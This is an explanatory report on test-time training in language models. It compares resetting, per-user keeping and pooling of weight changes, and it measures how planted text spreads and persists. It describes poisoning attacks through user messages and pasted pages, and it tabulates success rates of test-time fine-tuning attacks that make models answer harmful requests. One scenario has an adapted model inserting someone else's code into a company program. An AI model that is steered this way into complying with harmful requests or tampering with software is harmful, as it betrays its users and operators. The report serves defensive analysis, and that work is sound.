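# Resetting or keeping weight changes in models that train at test time

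## How a model trains on its input, and where the changes can be kept

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that the developer sets during training. In most products the weights stay fixed after release and are the same for every user, so what a user types affects the model only while the text remains in the conversation. Before or between its answers, a model that uses test-time training adjusts some of its weights by training on the text it receives.

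Training at test time can reduce the computation needed to process long documents and can improve answers on unfamiliar material. Unlike with a fixed model, whoever runs the model must then decide whether to discard the changed weights, keep them for the person whose text produced them, or use them for everybody. This decision matters for security because text that somebody has planted in a document changes the weights in the same way as legitimate text.

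### Why a gradient step stores information

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During training the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program compares that forecast with the token that really follows. The loss for one token is

ℓ = −log p(actual next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A gradient step moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, and the learning rate η scales that distance.

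Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, note that every token in a prompt supplies this training signal without any labelling, because the token after it is already there to compare with the model's prediction. If a leaflet says that a clinic opens at seven and the model expected "nine", the loss at "seven" is high, and a gradient step makes "seven" slightly more probable after similar words. That change stays in the weights even if the leaflet is then removed from the conversation.

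The course notebook *NL-4 — End-to-end test-time training* isolates the effect of weight updates in a toy experiment. Its small network sees only the current symbol, so it can store information about earlier symbols only in its weights. Each test sequence follows its own random rule for which of 16 symbols comes after which, so nothing learned beforehand can help. Without updates, the loss stays at 2.78, the level of guessing. With a gradient step after every four symbols, the loss falls to almost zero by the last eight of 64 positions.

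The idea is older than its current name. In dynamic evaluation, a model takes gradient steps on the test documents it has already processed. *Mind the Gap* (2021) traces this method back to 2010, and *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) used it to raise the probability a model assigns to patterns that recur within a text.

### One system in detail

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) built a language model around such updates to reduce the computation needed for long inputs. They started from the Transformer, the standard design for language models, which stacks many similar blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which retrieves information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. With full attention, the model uses every earlier token each time it processes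 a new one, so the computation per token grows with the length of the input.

Their system, End-to-End Test-Time Training, restricts attention to a sliding window of the latest 8K tokens (8,192) and relies on the weights for anything older. It works through the input in batches of 1K tokens. For batch i, the model predicts all the tokens with its current weights W_{i−1}, averages the gradients of their losses, and takes one step:

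W_i = W_{i−1} − η × (1/b) × Σ ∇ℓ_t(W_{i−1})

Here b is the batch size, 1K tokens, and the sum runs over the tokens t in the batch. The next batch uses W_i. An input of 128K tokens, roughly a 300-page novel, leads to 128 updates. The attention window has to be at least as long as the batch, because the model has not yet updated its weights on the current batch and can use those tokens only through attention.

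In use, the model updates only the MLP layers in the last quarter of its blocks, which means 8 blocks of 32 in the largest model. Tandon and colleagues kept the attention, embedding and normalisation layers fixed because updating them made training unstable. They also gave each updated block a second MLP that stays fixed, to preserve what the model learned before release. When the model writes a long answer, it also takes a gradient step on every 1K tokens it generates.

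The starting weights, W_0, need special preparation. Ordinary training optimizes weights to predict well without further updates, whereas Tandon and colleagues trained W_0 so that the loss would be low throughout the later updates. In the notebook's toy problem, starting weights from ordinary training reached an average loss of 0.89 with updates, compared with 0.37 for weights prepared for updating.

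At 128K tokens, the largest model, with 3 billion weights, processed its input 2.7 times as fast as a full-attention model of the same size and had a lower average prediction loss. Some of that lower loss cannot come from test-time updates, because the advantage already appears in the first 1K tokens, before any update has happened. Exact recall was far worse. When Tandon and colleagues hid a pass-key in 128K tokens of unrelated text, full attention retrieved it 99% of the time and their system 6%, about the same as a sliding window with no updates (7%). So the weights kept something useful about the text's general patterns but almost nothing of an isolated string. Planted text that works by being repeated word for word probably loses most of its effect once it leaves the window, but planted text that shifts a general tendency may not.

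In the experiments, the model starts afresh for each document. Tandon and colleagues define W_0 as the initial weights at test time, and mention that they discarded short training documents to avoid resetting the MLPs at the boundaries between documents. The notebook, which explains a simplified version of the released code, also starts every sequence from W_0 and carries nothing between independent documents. Sequences processed in parallel each have their own copy of the changing weights, so changes made for one do not affect another. The code's evaluation routine discards the last set of weights when a sequence ends. A program that continued the same text would keep them, and the update rule also allows an operator to keep them for longer.

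### Adapters

End-to-End Test-Time Training needs a model that its developer has trained for the purpose. Many other systems start from an existing model and put the changes in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that train while the released weights, called the base weights, stay fixed. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a large weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA and only B and A change. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries. A rank-16 adapter for it, made of a 4,096-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-4,096 matrix, has about 131,000, or less than 1% as many.

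In *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026) study a chat service that trains an adapter on users' messages. The adapter starts at zero. The model answers each message with the current adapter, and the service then takes one training step on that message alone, leaving out the earlier conversation and the model's replies. Messages that the model predicts badly get more weight in the update, so unfamiliar text changes the adapter more than routine text does.

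An adapter makes it easy for the operator to reset or keep weight changes, because it stores them separately from the model. Deleting the adapter restores the base weights exactly, and saving one adapter per customer takes little storage. Updates to the model's own layers take more. In the version of End-to-End Test-Time Training with 760 million weights, 88 million change in use, so a private copy of those weights for each user would take about 176 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

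### Four choices about what to keep

The shortest-lived weight changes last for one answer or one task. For example, a student uploads a novel and asks for a summary. The model trains on the novel, writes the summary, and returns to its base weights before the next request. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) treats a reset after each generation as standard practice, and Ouyang and colleagues restore the original weights after every test example. A task can also take many answers, so a model that operates software might keep its adapter until it finishes a job.

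An operator can instead keep the changes until the session ends. For example, when somebody plans a holiday over an afternoon's chat, the model adapts to each message, and the operator deletes the adapter when the chat closes. Feng and colleagues study this arrangement. Discarding the changes after an answer, a task or a session is an episodic reset. The three differ in the length of the episode, which is the period of use before the changes are discarded.

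Per-user accumulation carries the weight changes from one person's use across sessions and keeps them separate from everyone else's. After a year with the same assistant, a translator could expect it to use her clients' preferred terms without pasting in a glossary every morning. Tandon and colleagues name this personal learning as one of the two aims behind test-time training and compare it to a brain learning within one person's life, although their experiments never keep the weights that long.

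With pooled updates, changes learned from many users' inputs go into weights that serve all of them. A phone company's support assistant might train every night on the day's customer chats and use the updated weights for every customer the next morning. Tandon and colleagues contrast personal learning with a chatbot whose developer updates it hourly with new information from the Internet, so that it is the same for every user at any given moment. Pooled updates, as the term is used here, come from the users' own inputs instead, so any user can contribute to the weights that serve all the others.

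Computer vision researchers made similar distinctions before the practice spread to language models. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2023) distinguishes between methods that start from the original weights for each batch of images and methods that continue from the previous batch's weights. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes an intermediate setting, in which the model keeps adapting while it sees one kind of data and resets before the next.

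The word "episodic" can mislead in that field, however. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Episodic Testing Scenarios*, use it for test conditions that recur, such as the day and night views of a surveillance camera. Their model does not reset when conditions recur, and they examine whether it still works after adapting to the same conditions many times. "Episodic" therefore describes the data in their paper, whereas in "episodic reset" it describes how long the operator keeps the weights.

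### Injected content and attack success rate

Injected content is text that someone, possibly the user, places in the input so that training on it changes the model's later behaviour. In the service that Feng and colleagues study, the attacker has no more access than an ordinary customer and chooses only what to type and in what order. The attacker can still steer the adapter, because it trains on the attacker's messages.

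A third party can also supply the text, by writing a web page or file that the model later reads for someone else. Whether such text reaches the weights depends on what the system trains on. End-to-End Test-Time Training takes its gradient over every token in the input, so it trains on a page the user asked about in the same way as on the user's question. The chat service in Feng and colleagues' study trains only on user messages, so a page the user pasted into a message would enter the update, but a page fetched by a search tool would not. Antonelli and colleagues also consider services that train on worked examples or retrieved passages that the attacker provides.

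Planted instructions can also mislead a model with fixed weights, but they stop affecting its answers once the text leaves the conversation. When the model has trained on them, how many later answers they affect, and for how long, depends on which of the four choices the operator has made. The next section defines these two quantities, reach and lifetime, exactly.

Most experiments measure harm by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Feng and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful requests and had a second language model grade every reply from 1 to 10, counting 7 or more as a success. They report the rate for a single reply, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and the rate for best of ten, which counts a request if any of ten randomly sampled replies complies. The two rates can differ widely. If each reply independently had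 a 5% chance of complying, the single-reply rate would be about 5% and the best-of-ten rate about 40%.

Planted text affects the model through the conversation as well as through the weights, so a raw attack success rate does not show what the training added. To separate the two effects, Feng and colleagues reran every attack with the same user messages but with the updates switched off, a control this report calls a matched frozen run. The model's replies can differ between the two runs from an early turn, so the comparison also includes any help the attacker gets from the altered replies.

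Changes to a model's weights can make its replies harder to grade. Antonelli and colleagues found that a model trained hard on a single prompt sometimes produces garbled text, and that automatic graders misclassified some of it as compliance, which inflated the attack success rate by up to 13 percentage points. The researchers counted garbled replies as safe. The attack success rate also misses injected content with a different purpose. For example, a web page could train a model to favour one brand of medicine, or to repeat a false date, without changing the rate.

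## Measuring how far injected content spreads and how long it lasts

Suppose someone pastes a web page into a chat, and the page contains a planted sentence recommending a particular painkiller. The model trains on the whole page, including that sentence. The reach of the planted sentence is the number of answers the model then gives with the changed weights. Its strength is how much it changes the model's behaviour, and its lifetime is how long that change takes to fade. A sentence can have a large reach and almost no strength, for example when the model uses the changed weights to answer thousands of people who never ask about painkillers.

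### Definitions

An answer counts towards reach if the model generates it after a gradient step on the injected content and before the operator removes the resulting weight changes. Reach can be a number of answers or a number of people who receive them. An answer counts even if the changed weights do not affect it, as is probably the case if the same user next asks for the time of a train. Reach is therefore an upper limit on the number of answers that the changed weights alter. An operator can calculate it from the traffic and the reset policy, without knowing what the attacker will write.

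Strength compares two runs on the same inputs:

strength = B(updates on) − B(updates off)

B is the behaviour being measured, such as the share of harmful requests the model answers, or the share of headache questions for which it recommends the planted brand. The run with updates off is the matched frozen run. If the model recommends the brand in 12% of answers with updates on and 5% with them off, the strength is 7 percentage points.

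The choice of B can change the result a great deal. Feng and colleagues tested the adapted weights by themselves by removing the conversation and sending only the final harmful request to Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. It complied with 8% of requests when it used the adapter from the attack session, and with 1% when it used an untrained adapter. With ten sampled replies per request, the best-of-ten rates were 35% and 5%. The effect of the weights was therefore 7 points if the attacker can try once and 30 points if the attacker can try ten times.

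Training on any text may change a model's behaviour a little, and comparing against a frozen run cannot separate that change from the effect of the planted text. Feng and colleagues added runs in which the model answered the attacker's messages but trained on unrelated text, or on harmless text about the same topic. In these runs, most of the increase in compliance disappeared, so that part came from the content of the messages rather than from updating itself.

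Lifetime is the number of later updates after which the strength falls below a stated level and stays there. Federated learning, where many devices jointly train one shared model, has a similar measure. An attacker who controls some of the devices can train a backdoor into the model, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) measures how long a backdoor lasts after the attacker stops taking part. It sets a threshold, normally 50%, for the model's accuracy on the attacker's examples. In a model that predicts the next word, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% after 11 rounds of training, while the paper's own backdoor, designed to last, stayed above it for 67. The ordinary backdoor took 24 rounds to fall to zero, so a threshold of zero would more than double its lifetime. *Chameleon* (2023) uses the same measure, counting from the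 round in which the attacker finishes.

The condition requires the strength to stay below the level because an effect can come back. Zhang and colleagues write that the lifespan ends when accuracy first drops below the threshold, but their formula uses the last time accuracy is above it. The two differ if accuracy later rises back above the threshold. The last time is safer for an operator who wants to know when the danger is over.

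A frozen run is a poor baseline for measuring how long injected content lasts, because later updates from ordinary text also change the model. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) used a better comparison in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*. They trained two models on the same data, gave one some extra examples, and then continued training both on the ordinary data alone. At intervals they tested whether an attack could identify the model that had received the extra examples. They count an example as forgotten after k steps if the attack at that point succeeds no more often than a chosen level α. The same design measures the lifetime of injected content if the experimenter tests for the planted behaviour instead.

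How much injected content appears to remain depends on how it is tested. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* that a model could fail every question about a fact while keeping a median of 69% of the log-probability that training had added to a sentence stating it.

### Limits on reach

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) notes that when an assistant stores text between requests, an attack can outlast the request in which it arrives. Stored weight changes can also make an attack persist, and its reach depends on who receives answers from the changed weights and for how long.

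If the operator discards the weight changes after each answer, injected content reaches at most one answer. It reaches none if the model answers first and trains afterwards, as in the chat service that Feng and colleagues study. If the operator discards the changes after each task, injected content can reach only the answers left in that task. In a session of n turns, content that arrives at turn j can reach the n − j answers that follow, plus the answer at turn j if the model trains before it replies.

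With per-user accumulation, reach grows with time but stays limited to one user. A user who sends r requests a day receives up to r × D exposed answers during the D days before the operator resets the adapter. With pooled updates, every user receives answers from the changed weights, so reach is up to U × r × T answers, where U is the number of users and T is the number of days between the release of the changed weights and their removal.

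Take an invented service with 10,000 users who each send 20 requests a day in sessions of ten turns. The model trains on each message before answering it, and the third message of one user's session contains the planted sentence. These illustrative numbers give the following reach:

| What the operator does with the changes | Exposed answers | People who receive them | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
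| Discards them after the answer | 1 | 1 | the reply at turn 3 |
| Keeps them for the session | 7 more, so 8 | 1 | turns 4 to 10, plus turn 3 |
| Keeps them for that user for 30 days | about 600 | 1 | 20 × 30 |
| Pools them at once and rolls back after 3 days | 600,000 | up to 10,000 | 10,000 × 20 × 3 |

Keeping weight changes for a month exposes 75 times as many answers to injected content as keeping them for the session. Pooling them for three days exposes a thousand times as many as keeping them for a month. Once the changes are pooled, the operator can limit the damage only by rolling them back quickly. A rollback after three hours would leave 25,000 exposed answers, and one after 30 days would leave six million.

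To undo an injection, the operator has to restore a copy of the weights saved before it happened, because deleting the planted message from the records does not undo its gradient step. Restoring a copy from three days ago also discards whatever the model learned from up to 600,000 other messages. If the service updates its pooled weights once a night, the operator has some hours to find the message before it affects the released model. If nobody finds it in that time, the delay does not reduce how far its effect spreads.

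All these figures are for a single injection. If 500 of the users paste the same web page into their own chats, each user's weights receive a separate injection. This exposes 500 answers if the system discards the changes after each answer, and up to 300,000 if it keeps them for each user for 30 days. Separate adapters protect users from one another's messages, but not from a page that many of them paste into their chats.

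### Three rules that limit lifetime

An operator can also remove weight changes on a schedule, without having noticed any attack. The simplest rule is a full reset to the base weights after every N updates, which *RDumb* (2023) applies to image models. If content is injected at update j of the cycle, N − j more updates follow before the reset. When the timing is random, the average is (N − 1)/2. With N = 200, that is about 100 updates on average and 199 at most. An attacker who can guess the schedule can get close to the maximum by sending the text just after a reset.

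A full reset removes all injected content from the weights, however the planted text works. The operator also has to clear the optimizer's state. *RDumb* updates its weights with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. If those averages are kept after the reset, the next few updates can carry a trace of the injected content back into the weights.

The operator can instead pull the weights back a little at every update. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* uses this rule, so that recent text counts for more than older text:

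W_i = W_{i−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{i−1}) + λ(W_0 − W_{i−1})

W_0 stands for the base weights, η for the learning rate and λ for the fraction of the difference that each update removes. If d_i is the difference between W_i and W_0, the rule becomes

d_i = (1 − λ)d_{i−1} − η∇ℓ(W_{i−1})

Suppose the gradient step on the injected content adds a change δ to this difference. Every later update multiplies δ by 1 − λ, so a fraction (1 − λ)^k of it remains after k updates if nothing reinforces it. The remaining fraction falls to c after ln c / ln(1 − λ) updates. With λ = 0.01, half is left after about 69 updates and 5% after about 298.

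The residue never reaches exactly zero, so decay alone shortens the lifetime but does not cap the reach. If the model gives one answer per update, the residues in all the exposed answers add up to 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, the equivalent of 100 answers at full residue. Decay also limits how far the weights can drift. If each gradient step moves them by at most s, they stay within s/λ of the base weights, or 100 full steps when λ = 0.01. A full reset every N updates limits the drift to N × s.

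A third rule restores randomly chosen weights. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Fink and colleagues, 2022) adapts image models and, after each update, resets each weight to its original value with probability p, which is 0.01 in its experiments. The probability that a weight has not been reset after k updates is (1 − p)^k, so the expected remaining change shrinks at the same rate as under decay with λ = p. But after 69 updates, decay has halved the injected change in every weight, whereas random restoration has removed it entirely from about half of the weights and left it intact in the rest. An adapter matrix with 131,000 entries would need roughly 1,200 updates to reset every entry at least once.

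The formula must also describe the weights that produce the answers. Wang and colleagues keep two copies of the model, a student and a teacher. Gradient steps update the student, and the teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's, gives the answers. Their rule restores only the student, so injected content can remain in the teacher after it has left the student. *CTTA-T* (2025), which applies random restoration to text models, restores the teacher instead.

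The same lifetime in updates can mean very different lengths of time. In the invented service, a half-life of 69 updates is about three and a half days for one user's adapter, which updates once per request. It is about 30 seconds for pooled weights that update on every request from every user, and 69 days if the operator updates the pooled weights once a night.

### Cases that strain the definitions

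Some people keep a single chat open for months, and a model that operates software can work on one job for weeks. Resetting the weights at the end of such a session doesn't limit how many answers injected content can affect. At 20 requests a day, a chat that stays open for 30 days exposes about 600 answers to injected content, as many as per-user accumulation does over the same period. An operator who relies on session resets therefore needs a maximum session length, set in answers or updates.

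If 200 employees of a company share an account and each sends 20 requests a day, an adapter that the operator keeps "for the user" for 30 days is used for 120,000 answers. The updates are pooled across those employees, even if the operator describes them as per-user. The count of people in reach has to include everyone who receives answers from the adapter, including the company's customers if it puts the assistant on its website.

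Suppose the planted sentence concerns a medicine that comes up in one request out of 10,000. In the pooled version of the service, reach is still 600,000 answers, but only 60 of them concern the medicine. If the sentence changes half of those, it alters 30 answers. An operator who measured strength on a random sample of requests would find an average of 0.005 percentage points, which no monitoring would pick up, even though the strength on requests about the medicine is 50 points. Strength therefore has to be measured on requests that the planted text is likely to affect.

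Feng and colleagues found the same pattern on a smaller scale. The adapter that produced 8% compliance on its own session's harmful request produced only 2.1% on the other 99 harmful requests, close to the untrained adapter's 1%. All of the answers to those 99 requests were exposed, but the exposure changed very few of them.

### Where real networks depart from the formulas

The decay formula describes a change in the weights, and behaviour need not shrink in proportion. Feng and colleagues use a linear approximation for small changes, where each update adds a separate amount to the log-probability of a given reply. If that holds, halving the residue halves the added log-probability, but the increase in probability shrinks by more than half. For example, adding 3 to the log-probability of a harmful reply raises its probability from 1% to about 20%. After one half-life, the addition is 1.5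 and the probability is about 4.5%.

Behaviour can also change suddenly. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four open chat models and measured how many of 80 harmful requests each one answered. Small changes made almost no difference, but beyond a certain distance from the original weights the models' safety collapsed almost at once, while their general abilities declined gradually. Peng and colleagues call the safe region around the original weights a safety basin. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adds that a model can leave the basin in one large step but may stay inside it over many small ones.

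If an attack works this way, the half-life is a poor predictor of when it ends. Suppose injected content pushes the weights four times as far as the edge of the basin. Under decay with λ = 0.01, the model stays unsafe for two half-lives, about 138 updates, and then becomes safe again fairly abruptly. Content that pushes the weights only half as far as the edge has no visible effect by itself, but it leaves less room for the next injection. Tests after each injection could find nothing wrong until one pushes the weights past the edge.

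*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) derives a guaranteed minimum for a model's safety score that depends on the distance between the fine-tuned and the original weights. In principle, an operator could use the limit on total drift to obtain such a guarantee, by choosing λ to keep the weights within the distance it covers. The guarantee applies to a model with random noise added to its weights, so the operator would have to serve the model in that form or accept that the guarantee does not strictly hold.

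The formula also ignores the effect of injected content on later updates, which arises because each gradient depends on the current weights. Training on ordinary text can erase the planted behaviour sooner than the formula predicts. The model's output can also reinforce it. End-to-End Test-Time Training takes gradient steps on text that the model writes, so if an answer repeats the planted sentence, the model trains on it again. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for assistants that store notes as text, records whether retrieved planted content came from the original notes, from newer notes that carry it, or from both. An experiment on weights would need to separate the original update from later training on copies, because a reset that removes the original update achieves little if a copy remains in a log that the model trains on next.

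An attacker can also repeat the injection. Under decay with λ = 0.01 and 20 updates a day, planting the same text once a day builds up a residue about 4.5 to 5.5 times that of a single injection. The residue stays in that range for as long as the attacker continues.

Ordinary training is not guaranteed to erase a change that the operator has no rule for removing. Jagielski and colleagues constructed a case with k-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups, in which a single unusual point determined how the algorithm divided the data, and adding more ordinary data did not undo its effect. The neural networks they tested did forget in practice, but some planted behaviours in neural networks persist. In *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), a backdoor in an image model remained effective after the attackers had left and only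 honest participants continued the training.

Counting updates is also misleading when they differ in size. Jagielski and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth partway through training. The model forgot examples from just before the cut more slowly than examples from just after it, because the later steps were too small to overwrite the earlier examples. Update counts are similarly misleading when weights decay at different rates. One version of the rule in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* decays weights faster if they usually receive large gradients. A weight that decays at a tenth of the normal rate has a half-life of about 690 updates instead of 69, so injected content that mostly changes such weights would last ten times as long. The backdoor of Zhang and colleagues lasts a long time for a similar reason, because it avoids the weights that other participants' updates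 change most.

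## Discarding the changes after each answer or task

An operator who discards the weight changes after every answer or task wants a planted sentence to affect that answer or task and nothing after it. A reset achieves this if four conditions hold:

- Only the weights carry the planted content forward.
- The reset restores everything the task changed, including the optimizer's averages and any other running statistics.
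- The server does not use the changed weights for anybody else's request before the reset.
- Nobody stores text from the task and later shows it to the model or trains the model on it.

The model draws its next answer from a distribution p(answer | W, S, C), where W is the weights, S is any other numbers the serving program keeps, and C is the text the model reads. The reset restores W_0 and S_0. If C also contains no trace of the planted sentence, the distribution is the same as if the sentence had never arrived, so no test of the answer could reveal a difference. The operator does not have to notice the attack or know how it works, whereas a filter has to recognise the planted text. But the argument needs all four conditions, and an ordinary product can break any of them.

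### Text and actions that outlast the weights

Some assistants keep written notes about each user and read them at the start of every session. Suppose the model trains on the web page that recommends a particular painkiller, and later writes a note that the user prefers that brand for headaches. The reset removes the weight changes but not the note, which the model reads in the next session. If the service also trains on its notes, the brand goes back into the weights at the start of each session. A note kept for 30 days exposes as many answers to the page's influence as keeping the adapter for 30 days would.

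Test-time training can also lead the model to write the note. Even if the page contains no instruction to save anything, a model whose weights have shifted to favor the brand is more likely to mention it when summarizing the conversation. The operator can reduce this risk by resetting the weights before the model writes the note. The planted sentence can still get into the note, because the base model has to read the conversation to summarize it.

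Conversation logs can spread the planted sentence to every user. If the operator trains the next release on last month's logs, the sentence can enter W_0, and every later reset then restores weights that contain it. In effect, the operator is pooling updates once a month. Deleting the planted page from the logs is not enough, because the logs also hold answers that the model wrote with changed weights, and some of those recommend the brand in the model's ordinary style. It is safer to ask the base model the logged questions again, without the page, and train on the new answers.

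Resetting the weights does not undo what a model has done in other software, such as sending an email. Suppose a model that maintains a company's booking program reads a forum post with planted advice, adapts to it, and adds somebody else's code to the program. The next day, a fresh copy with the base weights opens the program and finds the code there. It has less reason to doubt the code than it would have to doubt the forum post, because the code is now among the company's own files. To undo the damage, the operator needs a record of what the model did during the task and has to reverse the actions one by one.

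Planted content can also reach many people without persisting in the model. Suppose the invented service from the previous section, which receives 200,000 requests a day, has a search tool that returns the painkiller page for one request in 200. The model then trains on the page 1,000 times a day and resets after each answer. Over 30 days it gives 30,000 answers influenced by the page, although no weight change lasts beyond a single answer. That total depends on how often people ask about headaches and how long the page stays online, and it would be the same for a model with fixed weights that only read the page. Resets do make the problem simpler to fix, because blocking the page ends the exposure at once, whereas a service that pooled its updates would also have to roll back its weights.

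### What the reset has to restore

An operator can restore the weights and still leave traces of the task in the serving program. *RW-TTT* (Yang, Kou and colleagues, 2026) describes a server for models that train while they write. Besides the changed weights, the server's data for each request includes the position in the text, the attention layers' stored results for earlier tokens, and a buffer of material waiting for the next update.

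A reset also needs to clear the buffer of tokens waiting to be trained on, which is easy to overlook. End-to-End Test-Time Training waits for a full batch of 1K tokens, so an answer that stops partway can leave up to 1,023 tokens in the buffer. If the program restored the weights but kept the buffer, the next user's first update would include the previous user's text. That would break the reset and expose private text to another user's model.

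Stored attention results cause a similar problem. Servers often save them for text that many requests share, such as the operator's standing instructions, to avoid recomputing them. In a model that trains at test time, the results for the later layers depend on the changed weights. If the server saves them during one task and reuses them after the reset, the next answer depends partly on the discarded weights. The operator can avoid this by saving only results that the base weights produced.

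The operator also has to clear the optimizer's running averages and restore the weights exactly. Some programs add an adapter's product BA to the large matrix W to save time, then subtract it when the task ends. Computers round each result, so the subtraction does not restore W exactly, and small errors build up over thousands of tasks. It is safer to keep an untouched copy of the base weights and discard the working copy.

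An operator can test the whole reset by running the same request twice, once after the model has processed a task full of distinctive text and reset, and once from a fresh start. With the same random seed and hardware settings, the two runs should give matching losses on every token. A difference beyond rounding means that some state from the earlier task survived the reset.

### Keeping requests apart on a shared server

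While a task is running, the changed weights sit on a server that usually handles other people's requests too. Graphics processors are fast because they perform the same operation on many inputs at once, so a server processes, for example, the next token of eight users' answers together, multiplying all eight inputs by the same weight matrix. This works as long as the weights are the same for all eight users and do not change. Yang and colleagues point out that some servers, such as S-LoRA and Punica, can already apply a different adapter to each request in a batch, but those adapters stay fixed while the model writes.

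With test-time training, each request has its own weights, and these weights update at different times. If the server wrote every update into one shared copy, a malicious page in one user's input would affect the answers to other users being served at the same time. Resetting the weights a few seconds later would be too late to prevent this.

Yang and colleagues' system, RW-TTT, gives each request's changed weights an owner and a version number. It marks every step either as a read, which uses the weights to produce a token, or as a write, which updates them. Then it forms batches according to a few rules:

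- A batch contains only reads or only writes, and the weights involved must have the same type and shape.
- Each request must be at the version that the server last accepted for it.
- Two steps in one batch may not update the same owner's weights.

A write produces a candidate set of weights. Later steps can't use it until the server commits it to its owner and raises the version number by one. If the write fails, the server returns to the previous version. When too few compatible steps are ready, the server can wait for more, but only for a fixed number of steps, so no request waits indefinitely.

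The alternative is to keep requests apart by running them one at a time, which is slow. Yang and colleagues tested a 4-billion-weight model that updates part of its MLP layers after every 128 tokens it writes. With eight users at once, one-at-a-time processing produced 29.5 tokens per second in total. Three separate copies of the model, which used about the same memory as RW-TTT, produced 79.8. RW-TTT produced 274.6, which is 9.3 times the one-at-a-time rate and 3.4 times the rate of the three copies. Most of the gain comes from processing compatible steps together, which by itself reached 226.2 tokens per second. The gain shrinks when updates are more frequent. The main run contained 4,064 reads and only 32 writes, and in a test with much heavier updating RW-TTT produced about 175 tokens per second, still 5.9 times the one-at-a-time rate. These figures exclude the time for processing the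 prompt, so a person who uploads a long report and wants a two-line answer would see less benefit.

Batching changed the model's results little, if at all. On RULER, a set of 13 long-document tasks, the model scored 76.41 with RW-TTT and 76.30 with one-at-a-time processing on documents of 32K tokens. On documents of 64K tokens, it scored 67.72 with both methods. Average scores might hide an occasional mix-up between users, so Yang and colleagues also deliberately introduced five faults in owners, versions or rollback, and the system passed all five tests. The faults imitate programming errors, not deliberate attacks on the separation between users. The researchers did not test models spread over several machines, and they tested only four combinations of adapter and subject area.

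Keeping separate weights for each request also takes up memory. With 16K-token prompts, one graphics processor could hold seven requests but ran out of memory on the eighth. Operators under pressure to serve more people on the same hardware therefore have a reason to let requests share weights.

Researchers first found the danger of sharing in image recognition. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that adjust themselves to each batch of 200 images before labelling them. Many of these classifiers use batch normalisation, which rescales each image's features using the mean and variance of the whole batch, so anyone who can add images to the batch can shift the features of the others. With each of the six adaptation methods, ten malicious images made the classifier assign the attacker's chosen label to one image the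 attacker had not altered in at least 92.8% of trials on ImageNet-C, a set of deliberately degraded photographs.

The simplest of the six methods only recalculates the mean and variance for each batch and carries nothing over to the next, so in effect it resets every time. It was the easiest to attack, with a success rate of 99.5%. Resetting between batches could not protect the victim's image because it was in the same batch as the attacker's. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the classifier's weights and can see the other images in the batch. Wu and colleagues note that methods that adapt to one image at a time avoid the problem but usually perform worse. They reduced the attack's success, but did not eliminate it, by mixing in the mean and variance from the original training. *MedBN* (2024) continued the work on defending against malicious images in the batch.

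Language models normalise each token separately, so one user's text does not affect another's through a batch average. But the same harm is possible if the model trains on questions from several people before it answers them. Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, examined a method in which the model samples 64 answers to each question, treats the most common one as correct, and trains itself to give it more often. They trained the model on questions from mathematics competitions. They then added harmful requests equal to 60% of the number of maths questions, and trained for longer so that the model would see about as many maths questions as before.

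All five models in the study ended up worse at maths when their training included harmful requests than when they trained on the maths questions alone. Llama 3.2 3B started at 22.0% correct and rose to 31.5% without the harmful requests, but finished between 18.1% and 21.7% with them. Some models began to give stock replies, such as announcing a classic problem whose answer is 0. The people asking maths questions had not sent anything harmful, and a reset at the end of the run would not have improved their answers. Resetting after each task therefore protects users from each other only if each task belongs to one person, because planted content can affect anyone whose question is in the same episode.

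### Harm before the reset

Even a reset that meets all four conditions does not protect the model during the task itself. Antonelli and colleagues measured how much an attacker can achieve when a model trains before a single answer and discards the changes right after it. They tested seven open-weight chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion weights. They sampled ten replies from each model to each of 50 harmful requests after 1, 2, 5 or 10 training steps.

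The researchers compared three kinds of adaptation data: the request that the model is about to answer, alone; five short examples from the attacker that concern other requests; and a short opening for the model's own answer, also from the attacker. The table gives the best-of-ten attack success rate when the model trained a LoRA adapter. For each model and kind of data, it shows the number of training steps that worked best for the attacker.

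| Model | No training | Request alone | Attacker's examples | Attacker's opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 26% | 100% | 92% |
| Gemma 7B | 10% | 8% | 96% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2% | 22% | 98% | 88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0% | 16% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2% | 2% | 78% | 96% |
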